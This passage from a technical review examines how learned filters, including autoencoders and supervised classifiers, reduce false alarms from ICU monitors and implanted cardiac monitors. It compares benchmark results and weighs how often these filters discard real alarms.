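In the earlier example, the training errors averaged 0.10 and the threshold was 0.15. Suppose the hospital buys noisier sensors that add 0.06 to every score, so ordinary signals now score about 0.16. A filter that discards low scores would show nearly every alert, which is annoying but safe, while one that discards high scores would remove most alerts, including real ones.

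A sensor that smooths its signal more could have the opposite effect. A real event that used to score 0.17 might now score 0.13, low enough for the filter to discard it. A new group of patients can also shift the scores, because a network trained on adults scores a newborn's healthy heart rate as abnormal. An airline that moved a filter to another engine type would face the same problem.

There is little direct evidence on how much such changes matter in hospitals or aircraft. Chen and colleagues' success at a second hospital suggests that a score can still work in a new setting, but that result comes from only five patients. The method in *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) transforms the old and new data to resemble each other, then flags the 5% of records with the highest errors. If the data came from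 two wards, the transformation could hide an important difference between them.

### Slow deterioration

Suppose a patient is bleeding slowly and their heart rate rises by one beat a minute every ten minutes, from 75 to 105 over five hours. Within any ten-second window, it changes by less than 0.02 beats a minute. If the training data include healthy patients with heart rates up to 105, every window resembles a normal one and may get a low score. The warning sign is the rise over hours, and a network that receives ten seconds at a time has no information about it.

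The nearest evidence comes from industry. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes a network that processed reactor data in 20-second sequences while one sensor gradually drifted. The faulty sensor hardly stood out near the start but was obvious near the end. This comparison covered only two sequences and used the weights the network gave each sensor, not the reconstruction errors. In *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026), reconstruction errors rose clearly during major disturbances of an industrial process but reflected four minor ones weakly or not at all. The paper recommends tracking how the compressed codes move over time. A simpler version for a bleeding patient would compare each window with that patient's readings from several hours earlier.

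### Unusual events and important ones

Even a perfect measure of how unusual a signal is would miss some emergencies, because serious events can be common in an ICU. Heart attacks, for instance, barely stood out in Ibrahim and colleagues' ECG test.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh asked doctors directly whether unusual meant important. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built a system that looked for unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. It used no autoencoder, and its alerts concerned missing tests and drugs, or drugs continued unexpectedly, rather than vital signs. From past records, the system estimated how likely doctors were to make each decision for a patient in a given condition:

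anomaly score = 1 − P(decision | patient's condition).

The system scored each decision against the patient's condition on two consecutive days and used the lower score, so a decision had to look odd on both days to raise an alert.

The team trained the system on 2,878 patients from 2002 to 2004 and chose 222 alerts about patients treated in 2005 and 2006. Fifteen physicians, working in groups of three, judged the alerts by majority vote and found 121 useful. The share judged useful rose from 25% in the lowest band of scores to 66% in the highest. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010), the first report of the study, gives the range as 19% to 72%. The difference is probably because the team used Platt scaling then and later replaced it. The copies of both papers that appeared online in 2026 describe this same study.

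The AUC was 0.64 in both reports, so a useful alert outscored a useless one only 64% of the time. If a hospital had discarded the lowest band, a quarter of the discarded alerts would have been useful. Discarding that band therefore makes sense only if missing a useful alert is less than four times as bad as reviewing an alert.

Disagreement among the doctors was part of the problem. Pairs of reviewers gave the same answer on 59% to 80% of alerts, so no score could have matched every doctor. The team also chose mostly high-scoring alerts, so the AUC might be different across the full range of scores. In one case the system advised continuing heparin, a drug that prevents clots, two days after surgery. Stopping it was unusual but correct, because the patient was bleeding and had gone back to the operating theatre, facts that appeared only in the written notes.

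### Proposed repairs

The critically ill patient in the table has a normal reconstruction error but a very abnormal code. That code is eight times as far from average as the code of the patient with a heart rate of 90 and a breathing rate of 18. To catch such cases, some researchers estimate the density of the codes, or how common similar codes were in training, and treat rare codes as suspicious. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this always works, because an anomaly can have a code close to a normal one. Yamaç and colleagues found that the digit 8 had a code similar to that of a normal 5, even though its reconstruction error was large. It is therefore safer to use a density score alongside the reconstruction score than in place of it.

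*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* argues that density depends on how the data is represented. The same heartbeats can rank differently by rarity depending on whether the filter measures beats per minute or the time between beats.

Another repair is to store typical normal codes in a memory and have the network rebuild every input from those alone. Bouman and Heskes write that a memory can limit the reconstruction of distant anomalies, but also makes the network harder to train and much worse at rebuilding in general. For a standard arrhythmia dataset, Yamaç and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of anomalies caught with the share of flags that were correct. A memory autoencoder scored 51%, a density-based one 50%, and isolation forest, which uses no neural network, 53%.

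A memory may still help with contaminated data. *COMET* (2026) uses a similar store of typical patterns and remained robust on four of five datasets when up to 25% of the training time steps contained artificial anomalies. According to the paper, this is because scattered, varied anomalies barely affect the stored patterns. Emergencies in an ICU archive may be less varied, and a common type could become a stored pattern.

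*ARES* adds a density score to its locally adjusted error. With nine digits treated as normal, it reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for a plain or variational autoencoder. The gain was negligible on data about failures in a storage system. The density score might flag the patient with a heart rate of 160, but the local adjustment alone could not, because an error of zero is never higher than the neighbours' errors.

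The normalised autoencoder tackles the cause most directly. It treats the reconstruction error E(x) as a measure of probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) ÷ Ω,

where Ω makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the total is fixed, a low error in an empty region takes probability away from the real data. Training therefore lowers the error on real data and raises it at other points the network currently treats as likely.

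In the CMS Collaboration's tests, this training was unstable. At first the errors grew without limit. After a correction, the network eventually began to rebuild anomalies again, and the researchers could not detect this from the quantities it was minimising. The collaboration's version minimises the distance between the training data and the points the network treats as likely. It separated the new particles well, and the researchers could tell when to stop training without using any examples of them. Training can take up to ten times as long, but the finished network runs at normal speed. The test data had only eight numbers per record, against 210 in one of Sánchez and colleagues' engine windows, so the method still needs to be tested on long signals.

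Yamaç and colleagues instead corrupt normal examples and train the network to restore the original while keeping its output away from the corrupted version. On the digit test, enlarging the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.893, and their best network raised it to 0.929. On the arrhythmia data the F1 score reached 71%, but the researchers used labelled anomalies to choose which version of the network to keep. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of this kind of training, reporting that networks taught to correct artificial damage also correct natural defects in images. But Yamaç and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers only inputs close to the corruptions they tried, so a hospital would have to guess in advance what its emergencies might look like.

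None of these tests used alerts that a monitor had already raised. Whichever repair a designer chooses, Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the trained network for abnormal inputs that it rebuilds well. A simple grid is enough when the code has two numbers, but larger codes need an optimisation program. If the search finds a signal that a doctor recognises as a possible emergency, the filter is not ready for use. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed the faulty region.

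## How well have learned filters worked on hospital alarms?

Learned filters can remove most false heart alarms in recorded data, but they usually discard some real ones too. Researchers have tested them mainly on two public collections of alarms that ICU monitors had already raised. The best filters learned from alarms that experts had labelled as real or false. Filters that compare the signal with a generated reconstruction of it have done much worse, and adding reconstruction to a filter trained on labels has brought little clear benefit.

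### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, ran a competition in 2015 to find the best filter for false heart-rhythm alarms. Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, describe its data. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from monitors by three manufacturers, and experts labelled each one true or false. Competitors received 750 alarms for training, while the organisers kept the other 500, from different patients, as a hidden test. The alarms cover five rhythms:

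- asystole: no heartbeat for at least 4 seconds;
- extreme bradycardia: under 40 beats a minute for five beats in a row;
- extreme tachycardia: over 140 beats a minute for 17 beats in a row;
- ventricular tachycardia: five or more ventricular beats at over 100 a minute;
- ventricular fibrillation or flutter: a fibrillating or fluttering waveform for at least 4 seconds.

In the real-time category, a filter could use only the signal from before the alarm. In the retrospective category, it could also use up to 30 seconds from after it. The organisers scored each filter out of 100:

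score = 100 × (real kept + false discarded) ÷ (real kept + false discarded + false kept + 5 × real discarded).

Counting each discarded real alarm five times is a mild penalty. The hidden test includes 221 ventricular tachycardia alarms, 45 real and 176 false. A filter that discarded all of them would score 44, higher than the 20 it would score by showing them all.

The formula also implies a limit for discarding, like the one in the cost rule. If a filter discards one more false alarm, it makes one more correct decision. If it discards one more real alarm, it makes one fewer, and the bottom of the fraction grows by four. With the current score written as a fraction S, discarding an alarm raises the expected score when its chance p of being real satisfies

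p < 1 ÷ (2 + 4S).

At a score of 80, the limit is about 19%, compared with 1% in the earlier example, where a missed event was 100 times as bad as a review. A team that tunes its filter to the challenge score may therefore discard many more real alarms than a cautious hospital would accept. Au-Yeung and colleagues got their best scores by training their filter as if a missed alarm were only 1 to 1.4 times as bad as a false one.

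The challenge also provides little evidence about ventricular fibrillation or flutter, the deadliest rhythm. According to Zhou and colleagues, only six of the 58 alarms for it in the public training data are real.

*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2016 review, reports that the winning filters removed 88% of false alarms and lost 8% of real ones. With another 30 seconds of signal, they removed 80% of false alarms and lost 1% of real ones. Waiting for the extra signal would delay help for a patient in cardiac arrest by half a minute. Most of the best entries used rules written by experts, such as checking whether another channel showed a regular heartbeat, and neural networks did worse.

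### A supervised denoising autoencoder

Ventricular tachycardia was the hardest of the five rhythms to sort. Lehman, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning Approaches to Detect False Arrhythmia Alarms from ECG Dynamics*, built an autoencoder for these alarms that also learned from labels. It works in four steps:

1. A program finds the heartbeats in the last 25 seconds before the alarm. A separate classifier, trained on about 107,000 labelled beats from an older archive, estimates the chance that each beat is ventricular. The program then picks the three seconds most likely to contain ventricular tachycardia.
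2. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, turns each beat into 41 numbers. The program averages these over the three seconds. Ventricular beats are wider than normal ones, so more of their strength lies at low frequencies. Noise can imitate a single wide beat, which is why the method combines several.
3. An encoder compresses the frequencies from two ECG leads into 32 numbers. A decoder rebuilds the frequencies of both leads from those numbers, to which the researchers could add random noise.
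4. A small classifier uses the same 32 numbers to estimate the probability p that the alarm is real.

Training minimises two losses together:

total loss = reconstruction loss + classification loss.

The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error between the original and rebuilt frequencies. The classification loss is −log p for a real alarm and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss.

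Labels therefore influence both the 32 numbers and the final decision. Once trained, the filter uses only p to decide whether to keep an alarm. It ignores the reconstruction error, so its results don't measure how well a reconstruction score would work.

The researchers trained the filter on 337 ventricular tachycardia alarms and tested it on the 221 in the hidden set. It removed 151 of the 176 false alarms (86%) and 5 of the 45 real ones (11%). They write that it cut the false-alarm rate to 11.3%, which is the 25 remaining false alarms divided by the original 221 alarms. Staff would see only 65 alarms, and 38% of those would be false. The reported score is 77.59, although these counts give 79.3.

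The test included so few real alarms that the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 24%. The researchers also report the share of false alarms removed "when sensitivity is set at 0.89". If they chose this sensitivity using the test alarms, the result is somewhat optimistic.

Reconstruction itself seems to have helped only slightly. An ordinary neural network without a decoder, given the same beat frequencies, scored 71.65, and one that first compressed them with PCA scored 73.82. But the AUCs were 0.89 for the ordinary network, 0.88 for the PCA version and 0.91 for the autoencoder, with widely overlapping margins of error. When the networks used a single ECG lead, the ordinary one did slightly better with one lead and slightly worse with the other.

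The choice of input mattered more. The same autoencoder's score fell to 68.49 when it received the frequencies of the whole three-second stretch instead of those of single beats. Every method had an AUC below 0.70 on the raw ten-second waveform. Beat frequencies also reduced the need for labels. With only 25 labelled alarms for training, the autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.86 on beat frequencies, compared with 0.63 on the frequencies of the whole stretch.

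### Other filters tested on the same alarms

Au-Yeung and colleagues used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They gave the trees measurements such as the longest gap between heartbeats, and indicators of signal quality such as how similar consecutive beats are. Across all five rhythms in the hidden test, the forests removed 87% of false alarms and 8% of real ones, for a score of 79.89.

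The forests did badly on bradycardia alarms, so the team replaced them with a simple heart-rate rule for those alarms and ran the test again. The score rose to 83.08, and the filter removed 85% of false alarms and 5% of real ones. The second result is less trustworthy because the team had already seen where the method was weak on the first test.

Zhou and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains a network on pairs of signals. Each pair consists of the ten seconds before an alarm and an earlier stretch from the same patient. Training makes the network's codes for the two signals similar if the alarm is false and different if it is real. The filter removed 86% of false alarms across the five rhythms but also discarded 4% of real ones, and its score was 84.47.

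The network also received the output of an expert-written program from the 2015 challenge. It scored 60.69 without that output, and 78.90 with it but without the paired comparisons. So much of the network's success came from expert rules, and the expert program alone had scored 81.62.

For ventricular tachycardia, where a direct comparison with the autoencoder is possible, the methods were close:

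| Filter | False alarms removed | Real alarms lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2015 entry for this rhythm | 80% | 11% | 75.1 |
| Lehman, Krishnan and colleagues, autoencoder with labels | 86% | 11% | 77.6 |
| Au-Yeung and colleagues, random forest | 86% | 12% | 78.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, contrastive learning with rules | 83% | 9% | 78.8 |

The test included 45 real alarms, so each one is 2.2% of the total, and the differences in the third column amount to one or two alarms. The autoencoder did about as well as two methods that don't use reconstruction.

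Some published results look better but come from an easier test. Mousavi and colleagues, whose classifier is described in an earlier section, could not obtain the hidden alarms, so they trained and tested on the 750 public ones. Their results are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

### A larger test: VTaC

A test with 45 real alarms is too small to distinguish good filters from slightly better ones. In *VTaC*, Lehman, Moody and colleagues (2023) assembled a larger collection, limited to ventricular tachycardia alarms. They drew 5,742 alarms at random from 20,158 continuous recordings, taking at most five from any one recording. The recordings were made between 2013 and 2022 in the ICUs of three US hospitals, again with monitors from three manufacturers.

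At least two experts from a team of six independently labelled each alarm as true, false, uncertain or unreadable. The team included a technician with over 40 years' experience of reading ECGs. The two experts agreed on 79% of alarms, and about two thirds of the disagreements were settled by discussion or a third opinion. The researchers then excluded the 392 alarms still in dispute, 102 labelled uncertain and 211 labelled unreadable. Of the remaining 5,037 alarms, 1,441 (29%) were real.

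These choices make the alarms in the collection cleaner than those on a ward. The researchers dropped 12% of the alarms they had sampled, including those that experts found hardest to judge, but a filter used on a ward would have to decide on such alarms too. The limit of five alarms per recording also hides the effect of unusual patients, like the one who produced so many of the rhythm alarms in Drew and colleagues' study.

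The team tested eleven filters on 482 alarms, 137 of them real, using only the signal from before each alarm. Three of the filters were generative, and these come closest to a true reconstruction score. Each one uses part of a patient's recording to generate the signal that would follow if the alarm were real. It then measures the distance between the generated signal and the actual one, and discards the alarm if the distance is large.

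Such a filter discards alarms with high anomaly scores, as an artefact filter does, but it has learned from real alarms instead of clean signals. The researchers chose this approach because false alarms have many causes, while real ones share specific features. However, a real tachycardia with an unusual shape may differ so much from the generated signal that the filter discards it. The researchers note that ventricular tachycardia can look different between patients, and even within the same patient.

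The table shows the three generative filters and four of the others. The figures are averages over five training runs, except for those of the expert rules.

| Filter | False alarms removed | Real alarms lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeatGAN (generative) | 60% | 40% | 41.0 |
| TAnoGAN (generative) | 61% | 30% | 47.6 |
| Diffusion model (generative) | 52% | 15% | 52.5 |
| Expert rules from the 2015 challenge | 63% | 6% | 67.3 |
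| Autoencoder with labels | 79% | 15% | 68.8 |
| Convolutional network with contrastive learning | 82% | 7% | 79.1 |
| Fully convolutional network | 86% | 8% | 80.1 |

A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors along the signal. The best one in this comparison was trained only on labels, without learning to reconstruct the signal, yet it removed more false alarms than any generative filter and discarded fewer real ones. BeatGAN did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.60.

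The generative filters were at a disadvantage because they used a shorter stretch of signal, as longer ones needed too much computing power. The diffusion model had outperformed competing models on an older collection in which over half the alarms were real and every recording included arterial blood pressure. Only 36% of VTaC recordings included it. The researchers suggest that these differences explain the drop in performance. If so, the method suits few wards, since false alarms usually outnumber real ones and many patients have no arterial line.

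The autoencoder used the same combination of losses as the 2018 model, but its result is harder to interpret because Lehman, Moody and colleagues gave it the whole ten-second waveform and left out the step that finds heartbeats. Raw waveforms had already given poor results in the 2018 tests. Neither team ran a fair test of reconstruction, which would require training the same network with and without the reconstruction loss and changing nothing else.

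Waiting longer after the alarm did not reliably improve scores on VTaC. With five more seconds of signal, the best network's score fell from 80.1 to 75.8, and most other networks' scores changed little. Five seconds may be too short to help, since the 2015 winners had 30 seconds.

### Models from 2026

The results above date from 2015 to 2023, and newer models have beaten the best of them on VTaC. The highest score is 85.08, from a classifier that uses the ten seconds before the alarm, described in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026).

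During training, the network's internal code must drive a simple physical model of blood flow, which treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir, to produce a plausible arterial pressure wave. This unusual form of reconstruction should make artefacts easier to recognise, because a burst of ECG noise has no matching pulse. The researchers also changed the network design and added realistic disturbances to the training data, so the gain can't be attributed to reconstruction alone.

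Syed and Yasaei's network scored 83.33 (*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, 2026). During training, they hide one signal, such as the pulse, and the network predicts a summary of it from the others. This is also a form of reconstruction, used alongside a classifier that learns from labels. A more cautious version, which can also defer an alarm for review, removed 75% of false alarms and lost 1.5% of real ones.

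Syed and Yasaei claim only to have matched the fully convolutional network. Their margin of error extends down to about 79, so it includes the older score of 80.1. Even on 482 alarms, a gap of three or four points may be due to chance.

Wu, Deep and colleagues (2026), in *SL-S4Wave*, also reduce the need for labels, but without reconstruction. They first train a network on unlabelled recordings to give similar codes to a noisy signal and a filtered copy of it, and to neighbouring stretches of the same recording. They then fine-tune it on labelled alarms. They report that it outperformed competing supervised and self-supervised methods, needed fewer labels and also worked on rhythms missing from the first stage of training.

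*VTaC*, version 1.1 (Lehman, Moody and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 17,131 recordings, most of them unlabelled. It also includes each expert's separate verdicts, so researchers can now check whether filters fail on the alarms that experts disagreed on.

Newer models are not necessarily safer. *SigmaMedStat* (Ramachandran, 2026) used the 498 recordings in the public challenge data that had all four required signals. The system turns each ten-second piece of signal into an image of its frequencies and tracks how the images change over a minute. It removed 288 of 340 false alarms (85%) but also lost 65 of 158 real ones (41%), which gives a score of about 50 under the challenge formula. A different threshold would lose fewer real alarms but keep more false ones.

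The system gave more than 80% confidence to 85 of its 117 errors, and it dismissed one real asystole with 99% confidence. Sending only low-confidence alarms to a person for review would not have caught that error. Ramachandran points out that a stopped heart and a disconnected sensor can both produce a flat line.

In the results for individual rhythms, the largest group is 263 alarms labelled "ventricular flutter", but these are probably ventricular tachycardia alarms. The full public set has 341 alarms for ventricular tachycardia and only 58 for flutter or fibrillation.

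### Breathing, oxygen and newborns

Most of this research is on rhythm alarms, but some groups have filtered other kinds. Dey, Goswami and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Classification of Vital Sign Alerts as Real or Artifact*, classified alerts for breathing rate and blood oxygen. Clinicians wrote simple rules, and a program combined their outputs into approximate labels. Under one rule, a breathing alert counts as real if the rate calculated from the waveform is within 15% of the monitor's number. A random forest trained on these labels performed about as well as one trained on labels experts assigned by hand.

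About 70% of the alerts in that study were real. The researchers counted only readings that stayed beyond a limit for most of a period of at least five minutes, which excludes brief disturbances. When so many alerts are real, a filter has fewer false alerts to remove and more real ones it could discard by mistake. Results from the VTaC alarms, 71% of which were false, would therefore not apply to these alerts.

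Premature babies often stop breathing briefly, and their heart rate then drops. The review *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* reports that autoencoders and convolutional networks, combined with signal-quality checks, have cut false alarms for slow heart rates by about 36% while still recognising 99.2% of real events. These filters remove far fewer false alarms than the adult ones. The review doesn't report separate results for the autoencoders.

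### From recordings to the bedside

All the filters compared here ran on stored signals and did not affect anyone's care. Researchers have hardly studied whether they would help patients. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* finds no prospective evidence that filtering alarms with AI reduces deaths, brain injury or time in intensive care among newborns. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* reports only limited evidence that AI monitoring reduces illness or death in adults.

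Research on simpler measures has a similar gap. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviewed nine studies of steps such as setting alarm limits for each patient and training staff. These steps mostly reduced alarms and the fatigue they cause, but the studies rarely measured what happened to patients. A learned filter could likewise reduce alarms without making patients safer.

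In both public collections, an alarm is labelled real if the rhythm occurred, even if it lasted only five beats and needed no treatment. Many of these episodes are probably too brief to treat, as in Drew and colleagues' data. Some of the real alarms that filters discard may therefore matter little, but others may be the first sign of a cardiac arrest. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* notes that no public dataset records whether an alarm led to treatment. Researchers therefore can't yet use public data to find out which of the discarded alarms mattered.

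*Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* reports a confirmatory trial and a large external validation of a program that predicts cardiac arrest in intensive care. The program raises its own alarms rather than filtering existing ones. In the external validation, it produced about a fifth as many alarms as one standard severity score and a sixteenth as many as another, without missing more of the warning periods. Its developers still call for studies of whether it improves patients' outcomes. A similar study of a filter would also need someone to check the discarded alarms, because staff can't report a missed emergency if they don't know the monitor detected it.

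## What happens when alerts from patients at home are filtered?

Learned filters already remove alerts in routine care for patients at home who have an insertable cardiac monitor. Doctors place this device, about a third the size of an AAA battery, under the skin to look for the cause of fainting or an unexplained stroke. It records heart rhythm for up to three years. Clinic staff review the recordings later instead of watching them live, so a few hours' delay matters less than it would in an ICU. But a patient at home has no nurse nearby who might notice an event the filter hid.

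### AccuRhythm

The device maker Medtronic introduced a filter called AccuRhythm for its LINQ II monitor in 2022. It handles two kinds of alert: atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers that can lead to a stroke, and pauses, in which the heart seems to stop for a few seconds. Together these account for about 90% of false alerts from such monitors, according to Medtronic (2023). An alert passes through four steps:

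1. The monitor's own software detects a possible episode, for example because the gaps between heartbeats have become irregular.
2. The monitor sends the recording to Medtronic's CareLink network.
3. Neural networks on the company's servers classify the episode either as false or as "true or indeterminate".
4. CareLink hides the false episodes and shows the clinic the rest.

*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of episode that bypass the filter: those that coincide with symptoms, AF lasting more than an hour, and infrequent pauses. The one-hour rule makes sense because long detections are rarely false. In a study of an Abbott monitor, *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* (Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues, 2025), 79.9% of AF detections lasting at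 least two minutes were true, compared with 97.1% of those lasting at least an hour. Bypass rules don't help if the network fails to deliver an alert, as happened before Philips recalled software for one of its heart monitors.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medtronic trained the networks on more than a million expert-labelled ECGs. AccuRhythm is therefore a classifier, like the best filters for ICU alarms, and doesn't use a reconstruction score. Medtronic tested it on 1,856 AF episodes from 955 patients and 2,766 pause episodes from 382 patients. The table gives the results, and those from Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* for an older monitor, the Reveal LINQ.

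| Monitor and alert | False alerts removed | True alerts kept |
|---|---|---|
| LINQ II, AF | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| LINQ II, pause | 97.4% | 100% |
| Reveal LINQ, AF | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Reveal LINQ, pause | 78.4% | 99.9% |

The first version of the filter had removed 74.1% of false AF alerts on the LINQ II. All these figures come from the maker, Medtronic. The press release cites an internal white paper for them, and two of Katapadi's co-authors work for the company.

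The last column counts episodes, not patients. Someone with AF often has many episodes, and losing one of twenty may make no difference to their treatment. A patient who has had an unexplained stroke may have only one short episode in months, and finding it could lead a doctor to prescribe drugs that prevent clots. If the 0.8% of AF episodes lost by the filter came mainly from such patients, the harm would be much greater than a reader would expect from that figure. The published percentages are not enough to tell whether they did.

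### Smaller reductions in clinics

Clinics have seen much smaller reductions than 88%. Middeldorp, Thomas and colleagues studied LINQ II patients at 26 US centres in *Use of artificial intelligence algorithms to reduce transmissions in implantable loop recorders* (2025). The filter cut alerts by 20% and episodes by 40%, according to PaceMate's *New Study in Heart Rhythm Highlights Significant Reductions in Alert Burden*. The study did not rely on Medtronic's test sets, but its data came from PaceMate, which sells monitoring software, so it is not independent of the industry.

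The percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators. Medtronic's 88% is a share of false AF alerts, while the 20% is a share of all alerts, including true ones and those for rhythms the filter doesn't handle. If 25 of every 100 alerts were false AF alerts, removing 88% of them would cut the total by only 22%.

But the denominators probably don't explain everything. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) cites a review in which 59.7% of transmissions from 3,305 patients with these monitors were false. If 90% of the false ones concerned AF or pauses, and the filter removed 91% of those, as Medtronic reports for the two combined, clinics would see about half as many alerts. The bypass rules must account for some of the shortfall. Some may also arise because one alert can cover several episodes. If an alert contains one false episode and one true one, hiding the false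 one halves the number of episodes but leaves the alert in place. That would also explain why episodes fell twice as much as alerts.

Alexander and colleagues compared the number of alerts staff reviewed before and after the National Health Service in Scotland switched AccuRhythm on for all its patients on 25 May 2025. They followed 445 patients at four hospitals, nearly all with the older Reveal LINQ. Staff reviewed 4,261 alerts in the year before and 2,509 afterwards, a fall of 41%. The filter accounted for only part of this fall. It removed 1,007 alerts, so without it staff would have seen 3,516, still 17% fewer than in the year before.

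Some of that other fall may be due to a shorter second period. The researchers report 12 months, but the paper appeared on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months after the switch, so the period can't have been that long. A missing month alone would lower the count by about 8%. The filter's own share, 1,007 of 3,516 alerts (28.6%), is more reliable.

That average also covers large differences between patients and hospitals. About 31 patients, or 7% of the total, produced more than 90% of the alerts, so the result depends heavily on how the filter handled a few people's recordings. At one hospital the filter removed 31 alerts, but staff still saw more than before, 147 instead of 112. The researchers did not assess what happened to patients afterwards, so the study can't show whether any of the 1,007 removed alerts were real.

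Katapadi and colleagues compared monitors with and without the filter, using records of 19,320 patients at 140 US clinics. They counted non-actionable alerts, which technicians had dismissed as false, repetitive or already known. LINQ II patients had 3.5 of these a year, compared with 8.7 for patients with other monitors, a difference of 58.5%. The difference was 50.1% when they were compared only with patients who had other Medtronic models. The researchers did not adjust for differences between the patients, and the LINQ II is a newer device, so the filter may account for only part of the lower alert rate.

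The five reductions measure different things:

| What the researchers counted | Reduction |
|---|---|
| False AF alerts in Medtronic's test | 88% |
| Non-actionable alerts at 140 US clinics, compared with other monitors | 58% |
| Episodes at 26 US centres | 40% |
| All alerts at four Scottish hospitals | 29% |
| All alerts at 26 US centres | 20% |

A clinic can use the last two rows to estimate how much its workload will fall, but neither includes data on lost episodes.

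Better signals might remove some false alerts without any risk of discarding real ones. In the Italian study *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence*, Arabia, Calvi and colleagues (2025) found that every false alert left after AccuRhythm filtering came from a patient whose heartbeat spikes measured less than 0.4 millivolts. They recommend placing the device carefully, which would help the detector itself.

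### Which real episodes get lost

Crespin, Rosier and colleagues (2024), in *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, report a filter's mistakes in unusual detail. They tested software from the French company Implicity, which employs several of the researchers. The software combines measurements chosen by experts with features from a neural network, and classifies each episode as a normal rhythm, an artefact or one of several abnormal rhythms. The company trained it on 3,405 episodes labelled by nine specialists.

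The test used 879 episodes from 546 other patients, all of which the monitors had reported as abnormal. At least two specialists reviewed each one. They judged 283 to be false, 516 to be truly abnormal and 80 to be too distorted to interpret. The filter correctly labelled 215 of the 283 false episodes as normal (76.0%), but it also labelled 7 of the 516 abnormal ones as normal (1.4%).

None of the seven was a clear emergency. The specialists classified five as AF or a related fast rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, and two as other abnormalities, such as brief pauses from a mildly faulty natural pacemaker. In every case one specialist had first called the rhythm normal. The filter kept all 90 episodes of asystole and all 10 episodes of ventricular tachycardia.

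Ten episodes are too few to be reassuring, because a filter that lost a quarter of all ventricular tachycardia episodes would still keep all ten about one time in 18. The filter also labelled 6 of the 80 distorted recordings as normal, and nobody can say what was happening to those patients.

Excluding the distorted recordings, 7 of the 222 episodes (3.2%) that the filter called normal were real. Under the cost rule, hiding an average episode from this group makes sense only if missing a real one is less than about 32 times as bad as reviewing an episode. That ratio may be reasonable for a doubtful run of AF but not for asystole. Implicity's filter recommends which episodes to review first and keeps the others on the platform, so its mistakes are easier to correct than those of a filter that deletes alerts.

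The 76% figure is also lower in ordinary use. Crespin and colleagues took at most one episode of each type per patient, which gave rare rhythms extra weight. An earlier study of an unselected set found that the software would label 33% of all episodes as normal.

Abbott's filter kept all 1,004 true AF detections and removed 183 of 252 false ones (72.6%) in a test by Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues, some of whom work for Abbott. They compared the monitor with an external recorder that patients wore for up to a week. The filter removed the largest share of false alerts (81.4%) when the cause was harmless variation in normal rhythm, and the smallest (62.9%) when the cause was early extra beats.

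The external recorder makes this a stronger test than most, because it also reveals episodes that the monitor never detected. But all the true detections came from 39 patients with AF so severe that drugs had failed or were unsuitable. Episodes from the same patient tend to look alike, so the 1,004 successes are weaker evidence than the same number from different patients would be. The result may not hold for someone with fainting spells and no known AF.

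Some clinics may soon apply one filter after another. Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts*, tested a new filter on monitors from four makers. It removed 75.6% of false episodes and lost 5.7% of real ones on monitors with no built-in filter, compared with 61.6% and 1.7% on monitors that already had one. The new filter probably removed a smaller share of false episodes from the second group because the built-in filter had already removed the easy cases.

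Losses add up when alerts pass through two filters. If the first filter keeps 99.2% of real episodes and the second keeps 98.3% of those, 97.5% reach the clinic. The combined loss of 2.5% is about three times the loss from the first filter alone. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different mixes of devices and rhythms. Katapadi and colleagues warn that too many layers may make monitoring less sensitive, and note that nobody has data on how each layer performs before and after others are added.

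Biotronik, another maker, avoids some of this risk because its SmartECG software labels episodes it classifies as false but leaves them visible to the clinic. Bisignani (2024) judged that the software's mistakes create a limited risk of missing a relevant arrhythmia.

### Vital signs after discharge

Monitoring heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen at home produces far more alerts than an implanted monitor does. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2026) reports on 98 people recently discharged from a Copenhagen hospital. About half had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. For a median of 71 hours, they wore an ECG patch and a wrist oximeter and took their blood pressure every hour with a cuff.

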